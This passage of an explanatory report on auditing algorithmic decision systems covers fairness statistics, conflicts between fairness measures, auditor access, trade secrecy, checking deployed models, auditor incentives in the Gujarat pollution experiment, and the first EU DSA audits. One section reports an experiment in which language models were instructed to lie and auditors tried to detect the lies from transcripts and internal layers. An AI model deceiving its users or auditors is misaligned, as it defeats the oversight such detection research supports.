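A separate EEOC proposal matters more for measurement because it would end employers' duty to keep the records needed to analyze selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio without the guidelines, but they need those records to do it.

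### How many people an auditor needs

The gap between 50% and 40% could be luck. Suppose the tool really passes 45% of both sexes. Samples of 100 men and 100 women would still differ a little, and the standard error measures the typical size of such chance gaps:

√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

Dividing the observed gap of 10 points by the standard error gives a z-score of about 1.4. By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. The observed gap is therefore not significant at that level. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but z is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times.

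A result that isn't significant does not show that the tool treats people equally. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, an auditor with 100 people per group would find a significant gap only about three times in ten. That probability is the test's power. Researchers often aim for 80%, which in this case requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385 people per group

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps require far more data. Detecting a difference between 50% and 45% would take about 1,560 people per group.

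Very large samples create the opposite problem. If a tool passes 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, the gap is statistically significant, but the impact ratio is 0.99 and few people would call the tool unfair. American courts have used both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, which often lead to opposite conclusions. An auditor can avoid choosing between them by reporting the ratio with its margin of error. In the original example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09 with 100 people per group, and from 0.73 to 0.88 with 1,000.

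Small groups are the hardest to audit, and combining characteristics creates more of them, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before an auditor can show a statistically significant disadvantage. Many hiring tools reject most applicants, so a tool could reject all 20 members of a group and the auditor still couldn't show a significant disadvantage.

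The researchers propose a standard significance test when each group has at least 30 people with each result, and a Bayesian estimate otherwise. The Bayesian method starts from an assumption about which gaps are plausible and updates it with the data, so it produces a range even for a handful of people. The range will often be too wide to support a conclusion, but it shows the uncertainty, which a single ratio does not. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing single figures with fixed thresholds causes false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

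Significance tests also produce false alarms if the auditor runs enough of them. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

The obvious remedy for a small sample is to collect more data. The EEOC's guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from other employers who use the same procedure in the same way, and New York City's law lets auditors pool data from several employers. But pooling can hide a gap between groups, as in this invented case.

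| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 1.02 |

Each employer selects women at three-quarters of the men's rate, but the pooled figures show a slight advantage for women because most of the women applied to employer A, which accepts most applicants. An auditor should therefore compare men and women within each employer before combining the results.

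### When the applicants' sex is unknown

Many applicants leave demographic questions blank. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex applied in addition to the 100 men and 100 women. All 50 could be women. If the tool rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If it passed all of them, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

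Gerchick and colleagues give the general formula. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants could belong to any group, then

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

To get the range for the impact ratio, the auditor divides both ends of the range for the group's selection rate by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a result is above 1, the group might itself be the most selected, in which case the auditor should use its rate as the new denominator.

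This calculation holds the other group's rate fixed. If some of the 50 are men, the men's rate changes too, and the full range is slightly wider, from about 0.52 to 1.30. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tested the assumption that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. Missing data could have pushed 70% of the impact ratios in New York's published audits below 0.8 under the first assumption, and 28% under the second.

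A bigger sample doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and 500 people of unknown sex, the range is still 0.53 to 1.2. The auditor has to reduce the share of applicants whose sex is unknown, or at least publish the range.

### From selection to mistakes

Selection rates don't show why a tool chose someone. A gap between men's and women's rates might reflect a qualification the job requires, which an auditor can check by comparing men and women with similar qualifications. Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. A tool might lower women's scores for career breaks and raise them for language skills, so that the two effects cancel out on average while individual women gain or lose unfairly. Ferrara proposes a test for this in which the auditor estimates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's sex from those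 contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the tool is treating men and women differently.

Selection rates also don't show whether a decision was right. To judge that, the auditor needs to know what happened afterwards. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants and flags those it predicts will reoffend. The base rate, the share who do reoffend, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

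| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 75 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Precision | 300/375 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flagged. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, and it is easily confused with the true positive rate. A judge looking at a flag wants to know the precision, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate.

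Calibration applies to scores, not flags. A score is calibrated if, in each group, about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. A calibrated score can still have unequal precision at a given cut-off, since most flagged members of one group might score just above the cut-off while most flagged members of the other score far above it. The fictional bank's auditor made a weaker check, comparing average predicted and actual repayment in each group, so errors at high scores could have cancelled out errors at low ones.

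### Why the measures conflict

The tool in the table is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of people who reoffend. Yet someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an equation that ties the four figures together. In terms of the true positive rate, it is

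false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75%, for group B. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool's flags are never wrong.

A developer could make the false positive rates match, but only by making something else unequal. If the tool flagged another 90 people in group B who do not reoffend, both false positive rates would be 15%, but precision in group B would fall to 50%. Alternatively, the developer could keep precision at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 3.75% by flagging far fewer people in that group. The tool would then flag only 15% of the people in group A who reoffend, compared with 60% in group B.

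Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a score whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

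Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. They proved that all three hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. Because the theorem is about the scores themselves, no choice of cut-off can avoid it. It applies to human judges as well as software. Chouldechova also credits Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, with showing that equal precision and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ.

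### Choosing a measure

A developer can't use these theorems to excuse every gap. If the tool's flags were right only 60% of the time in group B, that group's false positive rate would be 10% instead of 3.75%, and the base rates would not make this unavoidable. With better prediction, the tool would also wrongly flag far fewer people. With precision of 95% in both groups and the same true positive rate, the false positive rates would be about 3.2% in group A and 0.8% in group B, though group A's rate would still be four times as high.

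The choice of measure should depend mostly on how being flagged affects a person. If it leads to detention, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because it measures how often people are flagged wrongly. If it leads to extra help, such as a place on a training course, the true positive rate matters more, because the people the tool misses lose out. Calibration matters when an official uses the score to make a decision, since otherwise a score of 30% could mean different levels of risk for people in different groups. Equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions, where the law or an employer's policy may call for them. Chouldechova considers them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

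Kleinberg and colleagues choose not to recommend any of their fairness conditions over the others. Statistics can show the drawbacks of each choice, but a legislature, a court or the organisation using the tool has to decide which drawbacks are acceptable. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count at least six kinds of fairness, so an auditor who had already seen the results could choose one that makes a poor tool look good.

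### Outcomes that nobody sees

All the error measures require the auditor to know what the correct decisions were, but in many settings the tool's own decisions prevent some outcomes from being observed. Suppose an employer hires the 300 applicants with the highest scores out of 1,000, and 270 of them do the job well. Precision is 90%. To calculate the true positive rate, the auditor also needs to know how many of the 700 rejected applicants would have done well, but nobody saw them work. The rate could be anywhere from 28% (270 of 970), if all of them would have done well, to 100%, if none would have.

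Comparisons between groups can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose recruiters see the scores but hire women only if they also have outstanding references. The women they hire may then do better than their scores predicted. An auditor could conclude that the tool underrates women, even if the scores are accurate for female applicants as a whole and the recruiters are at fault.

A decision can also prevent the outcome that would test the prediction behind it. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, the defendant has little chance to reoffend, so a mistaken prediction may never be discovered.

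### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead if it contains a poor proxy for what matters. The best-known example is an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients with complex illnesses for extra support, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm used predicted medical costs as a proxy for how sick patients were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients whom the algorithm selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

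The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a calibration audit based on cost records would have passed it. The researchers found the problem because they also had data on the patients' health.

Crime records raise a similar doubt. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as a future arrest, which depends on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, policing accounts for part of the gap between the groups' base rates. The equation still holds, but it describes errors in predicting arrests rather than crimes. An auditor of a hiring tool should be equally careful with managers' performance ratings, because if managers underrate older workers, a tool that does the same will look accurate.

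### Remedies and what they cost

Auditors have several ways to work around missing outcomes and missing demographic data. The cheapest is to test the tool on invented pairs of CVs that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's age. This test doesn't require outcome data, because the two CVs in each pair are equally qualified by design. It can also detect small effects. Suppose the tool treats both versions alike in 180 of 200 pairs, passes only the younger version in 15, and passes only the older one in five. The gap of five percentage points has a z-score of about 2.2, which is statistically significant. The same gap between two unrelated groups of 200 people, with selection rates near 50%, would have a z-score of only about 1.

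Auditors can often run such tests without seeing inside the tool. In experiments with small simulated models, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that estimates of the gap between two groups depended more on data and computing power than on access to the model's internals. Paired cases can miss unequal treatment because real people differ in more than one way. A tool that penalises career breaks would pass a test in which both CVs show unbroken employment, even if it rejects many mothers who have taken time off.

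An organisation can learn about rejected people directly by accepting some of them at random. If the employer above also hired 70 of its 700 rejected applicants by lottery and 28 did well, the auditor could estimate that about 280 of the 700 were suitable. The tool's true positive rate would then be about 49%, with a margin of error from roughly 43% to 57%. However, the employer would have made 42 poor hires. In lending, some of the people accepted at random would fall into debt, and few courts would release defendants by lottery. An organisation can limit the harm by accepting only people who narrowly missed the cut-off, but it learns nothing about those far below it.

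Outside data can sometimes show what happened to people after a rejection. A bank's auditor might use credit records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. The bank risks no new money this way, but linking the records intrudes on people's privacy and may require their consent. The records also leave out anyone whom every lender refused, and the other loans may have had different terms. When the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the one that matters, outside data may be the only remedy. In the health study, more cost records would never have shown who was sick.

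When an organisation hasn't recorded its applicants' sex or ethnicity, the auditor can estimate it, for example from names and addresses. Mistakes in the estimates tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a method based on first names misclassifies 10% of men and 10% of women in the original example, and that these mistakes are unrelated to whom the tool selects. Each group would then include some members of the other, so women's selection rate would appear to be 41% instead of 40%, and men's 49% instead of 50%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.84, which would make a borderline tool look safe.

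Names also reveal little about age or disability, and people may reasonably object to a stranger guessing their ethnicity. The auditor can ask a sample of applicants directly and use their answers to correct the estimates, though the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

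## What auditors need to see

An auditor can use a list of all the applicants, with each one's sex and result, to calculate an impact ratio for men and women, but not to work out why the tool rejected anyone. Auditors can learn different things from different kinds of access, and companies often decide which kind they get. The table shows what an auditor of a CV-ranking tool could learn from each.

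| What the auditor sees | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public behaviour, such as which job adverts a website displays | Whether the website treats visitors differently | How the tool ranks applicants |
| Answers to the auditor's own queries (black-box access) | Whether changing one detail of a CV changes the result | Why the result changed, and how real applicants fared |
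| Scores behind pass-or-fail answers (a form of grey-box access) | Whether people narrowly missed the cut-off or fell far below it | What produced the scores |
| The model's internal workings (white-box access) | What information the model uses, and faults that queries missed | Why the developer built it that way, and how recruiters use it |
| Training data, code and design documents | What the developer chose to do, and which risks it knew about | How the finished tool behaves |
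| Logs from real use | What happened to real applicants | How the tool would treat people who haven't applied |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to documents, data and other information about how a developer built a system and how people use it.

### What each kind of access adds

Outsiders can learn little about a hiring tool by observing it, because its rankings are private. Social media is easier to study, but companies can withdraw the tools that researchers rely on. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes how Twitter (now X) ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

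Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices, so a fault in the data doesn't prove a fault in the model. With queries, an auditor can test the model directly, including in situations that haven't arisen yet. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) points out that outside auditors have achieved a good deal this way, particularly when they also studied the social setting in which people used the system.

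Querying a system reveals faults more easily than it rules them out. A ranking tool that misreads one foreign nursing qualification would pass thousands of tests with CVs that don't mention it. Queries also don't show which part of the system failed, such as the model or a filter on its output.

White-box access can give better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. An auditor could collect thousands of neutral answers and still miss the one topic on which the chatbot panders. If the auditor found no trace of users' politics in the model's internal activity, the model would probably not be adapting its answers to them. But methods for reading that activity are still imperfect, so an auditor could overlook a trace.

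Even complete access to a model doesn't explain its developer's choices. Cen and Alur report that in about 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify it.

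Source code can reveal choices that documentation omits. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of the source code of FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence. The code left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA, which nobody could have discovered from the program's documentation. Leaving them out led the program to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

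### An experiment with access, data and computing power

How much access an auditor needs also depends on its other resources. Goyal and colleagues varied how far into a model an auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. They trained a small neural network to act as the auditor, using examples with known answers, and then tested it on new ones. They measured computing power by the network's number of parameters, the values it adjusts during training, and ran every combination of resources 64 times.

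| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of the auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect false reports | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Four language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

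The researchers used invented data to train the classifiers, which were simple models that made yes-or-no predictions from five input values. At the lowest level of access, the auditing network received only the prediction. Higher levels added the raw score behind the prediction, then the classifier's three internal layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

A fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A larger auditing network reduced the error in estimating this gap by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points, provided the network had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to more of the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The predictions already contain the information needed to compare their averages, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

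Access mattered much more in the second task, where the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that the network rates a random false report as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

When auditors saw only yes-or-no predictions, their AUROC stayed at about 0.50 (chance level), regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes auditors with very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger network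 rarely helped.

In the third task, language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes after an instruction to deceive, and the auditor had to spot the lies. Seeing one internal layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without internal layers. One layer and 3,000 transcripts together gave 0.98. Mistral was an exception, because extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

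Auditors and companies can use these exchange rates to negotiate. A company that refuses to reveal a hiring model's internals could offer many more queries instead, and an auditor measuring a fairness gap might lose little by accepting. The offer would be far less useful to an auditor who suspected the company of false reporting.

The experiments are a better guide to which resources matter than to how much of each a real auditor needs. The researchers knew the right answers and had more than a thousand classifiers to train on, whereas an auditor may have one model and no confirmed examples of false reports. Computing power mattered in the first task partly because of the method the researchers used. An auditor can instead estimate a fairness gap by subtracting one average from another, which takes almost no computing.

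The lie detector also worked poorly on kinds of lies it hadn't trained on. With the most data and access, its AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind it had trained on but 0.67 on others, and more data or access sometimes made it worse. None of the tasks involved real applicants or the recruiters who decide what to do with a score.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. Deeper access could expose more, and a leaked model could help criminals as well as competitors.

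Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing a model than against auditing it confidentially. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains that the case for withholding information from auditors is that preventing free-riding encourages innovation. But an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement isn't a competitor seeking to free-ride. Public agencies also claim secrecy, often because their suppliers' contracts require it, but occasionally to avoid oversight of tools they built themselves.

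Confidential handling doesn't satisfy every company. In 2005, the voting-machine maker Diebold refused to deposit its source code with an agent approved by North Carolina's elections board, although state law required it. After a series of court battles, Diebold left the state, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Courts often side with companies. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of these, a California court relied on studies and testimony that came largely from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it. A New Jersey court did grant access, after the defence pointed to the fault in FST. But outsiders had found that fault only because another court had ordered the release of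 FST's code, so a defendant may need access to the code to show a court why access is necessary.

Privacy is often a stronger objection, since a hiring tool's logs contain people's work histories and sometimes details of their health. But some ways of protecting privacy ruin the audit. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending in Georgia and another that predicted who had public health insurance in New York.

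Summary tables usually led to the right conclusion even after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals, unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. Small samples of individual records were riskier. When the true gap between groups was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25% of samples of 500.

Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, were even worse. One method of generating them made the models look fair to both groups however large the real gap was. An auditor shouldn't rely on such records to measure discrimination, even though a company might offer them out of concern for applicants. Summary tables are safer, but an auditor can do little with them to investigate the cause of a gap.

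### Safeguards for closer inspection

An auditor can examine a model in a secure room on the developer's premises without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Auditors could also work remotely through software that runs their analyses but never releases the model. In one proposal, they would develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data.

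Confidentiality terms can protect what auditors learn. Financial auditors already see companies' secrets under contracts that hold them responsible for leaks. Terms for AI audits should protect trade secrets without suppressing the findings.

Auditors can also get access in stages. For the most capable general models, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors deeper access when an audit needs to provide more assurance, and letting only some of them see the most sensitive material. An auditor of a hiring tool might start with queries and logs, and ask for the model's internals only after finding a gap that nobody can explain.

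The EU has put several of these safeguards into law for large online services. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) governs how approved researchers get data from these services. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions on access, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse a request. The authority that handles the request can require researchers to use a secure environment, whose operator must log their access and give them enough computing power.

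These rules cover services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, names LinkedIn as one and notes that the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026. The rules don't cover an employer's own ranking tool. Progress has been slow even for the services they do cover. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported in May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests since the process began in October 2025, but none had yet obtained access to data.

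Researchers who work without a company's permission risk retaliation. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Instagram, which ended under pressure from Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith researchers who follow established practices. This would make it harder for companies to retaliate, but it wouldn't oblige them to share data.

### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

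The system a company shows an auditor may differ from the one the public gets. An auditor with a reference copy of a model can compare its answers with those of the service in use. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues, who tested services offering Meta's Llama models and found that a third of the services deviated from the reference version.

A deviation doesn't prove dishonesty, because a provider may run the right model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore proposes treating a service as honest if its answers fit any legitimate set-up, not just the auditor's own. This reduces false accusations, but the auditor must know which set-ups are legitimate.

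Cryptography could provide firmer evidence. In an example from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a lender commits to a digital fingerprint of its approved credit-scoring model. When it scores applicants, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor confirm, without seeing the model, that the scores came from the approved one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a broader version in which the developer also commits to its training data, and auditors can later request calculations on the data and the model.

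Much of this work is still at the prototype stage. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that such methods typically need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of computation. They also prove only a narrow claim. A lender could prove that every score came from the approved model even if that model was unfair or loan officers ignored its scores.

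### Why records of real use are stronger evidence

Logs show how a hiring tool handled the people who actually applied, under the employer's own settings, and may also show when recruiters overrode it. A demonstration covers only cases that the company chose. New York City's rules for hiring audits allow test data only when there isn't enough historical data of this kind, according to Cen and Alur, though auditors there have had trouble obtaining it.

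The auditor should choose which records to examine, preferably at random from a complete log. If a tool mishandles 2% of applications, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled application (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). A much larger set chosen by the provider might include none.

Auditors can also use logs to help check which model was in use. They can run the sampled applications through the model that the provider supplied and compare the results with the logged scores. If the scores differ, the provider has to explain why. Logs from the employer are especially useful for this because the provider didn't select them.

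All this depends on somebody keeping the records. Cen and colleagues describe *Mehrara v. Canada*, a case about Chinook, software that displays applicants' details to immigration officers. The government deleted Chinook's spreadsheets every day. The court also considered the officer's working notes irrelevant, because it regarded the software as a way of organising information. The applicant therefore couldn't investigate whether the way Chinook presented the case had influenced the officer who refused it.

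## Who audits and who pays

Access to logs and models helps only if the auditor is willing to report what it finds. An auditor hired by the company it audits can lose business by reporting honestly.

Suppose a hiring-software company needs an audit every year. It takes bids from several firms and chooses one, so a firm known for harsh reports may never get the contract. The company and the auditor then agree on the scope, which could include the ranking model but leave out how recruiters use it. The company also pays the fee, and if firms compete on price, the cheapest may be the one that plans to test least. The company can hire a different auditor the next year. If the annual fee is $60,000 and the auditor hopes to keep the client for four more years, a bad report puts $240,000 in fees at risk, plus any consulting work.

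An auditor paid by its client can distort the result without being bribed, by giving the client the benefit of the doubt on every close question. Concern for its reputation should discourage this, since a report from a firm known to be lenient ought to convince nobody. But that works only if readers can tell a lenient audit from a strict one, and job applicants can't. Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act face a similar conflict when providers choose them.

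### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Originally, the plants hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

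The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

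The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
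- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but re-checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

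The reform reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had more to fear from an accurate audit. The regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, or to cut off their power, but rarely threatened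 plants that were slightly over.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the audit firms can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price.

### How far the result applies to AI

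The experiment shows that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked, but it does not show which of the four changes mattered most. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings.

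AI audits differ from pollution audits mainly in what a second auditor can re-check. A pollution limit is a number, and two laboratories can sample the same chimney by the same method. A second auditor could also recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, perhaps more easily, because the logs are saved. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether an employer's safeguards are "appropriate", and a bonus for matching the re-check would then reward the first auditor for guessing the second's opinion. The Gujarat model therefore suits the measurements in an AI audit better than the judgements.

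Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, and each plant visit took about a day. An auditor may need months to understand a complicated AI system, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Their results cover only two years, and they warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

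### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo yearly audits that cover their algorithms, and the audited companies hire the auditors. The same companies must share data with approved researchers. Their designation is based on size and implies no wrongdoing, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining VLOP*. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties for services of this size, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

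The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company meets each of its duties, which range from answering complaints promptly to managing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The company must publish the audit report. The law entitles auditors to all relevant data, including data on algorithms, and requires them to have the skills to examine it.

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Many of the big firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

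Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors checked the same duties at four platforms in that first round.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings worked throughout the year |
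| Show known minors no adverts based on profiling | Said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors |
| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that contracts made others responsible for advertisers' data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

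KPMG admitted it lacked evidence about TikTok's settings, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube received a positive one based on claims without published figures. This could discourage auditors from admitting uncertainty. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

Some of the published tests were very small. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content, EY inspected "a submission", apparently just one. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU rules require auditors to justify the size of their samples.

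The companies often supplied the audit criteria. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's agreement with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". Where the law uses a vague word such as "timely", EY tested Facebook against Facebook's own definition, which was 72 hours for users' complaints. Learning that figure is useful to the public, but a company can usually meet a deadline it sets for itself.

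The big firms were also reluctant to judge algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Campaigners had complained that the option to turn off profiling on Facebook and Instagram did not stay selected. EY did not mention the problem, perhaps because it had never worked out what the law required of that option.

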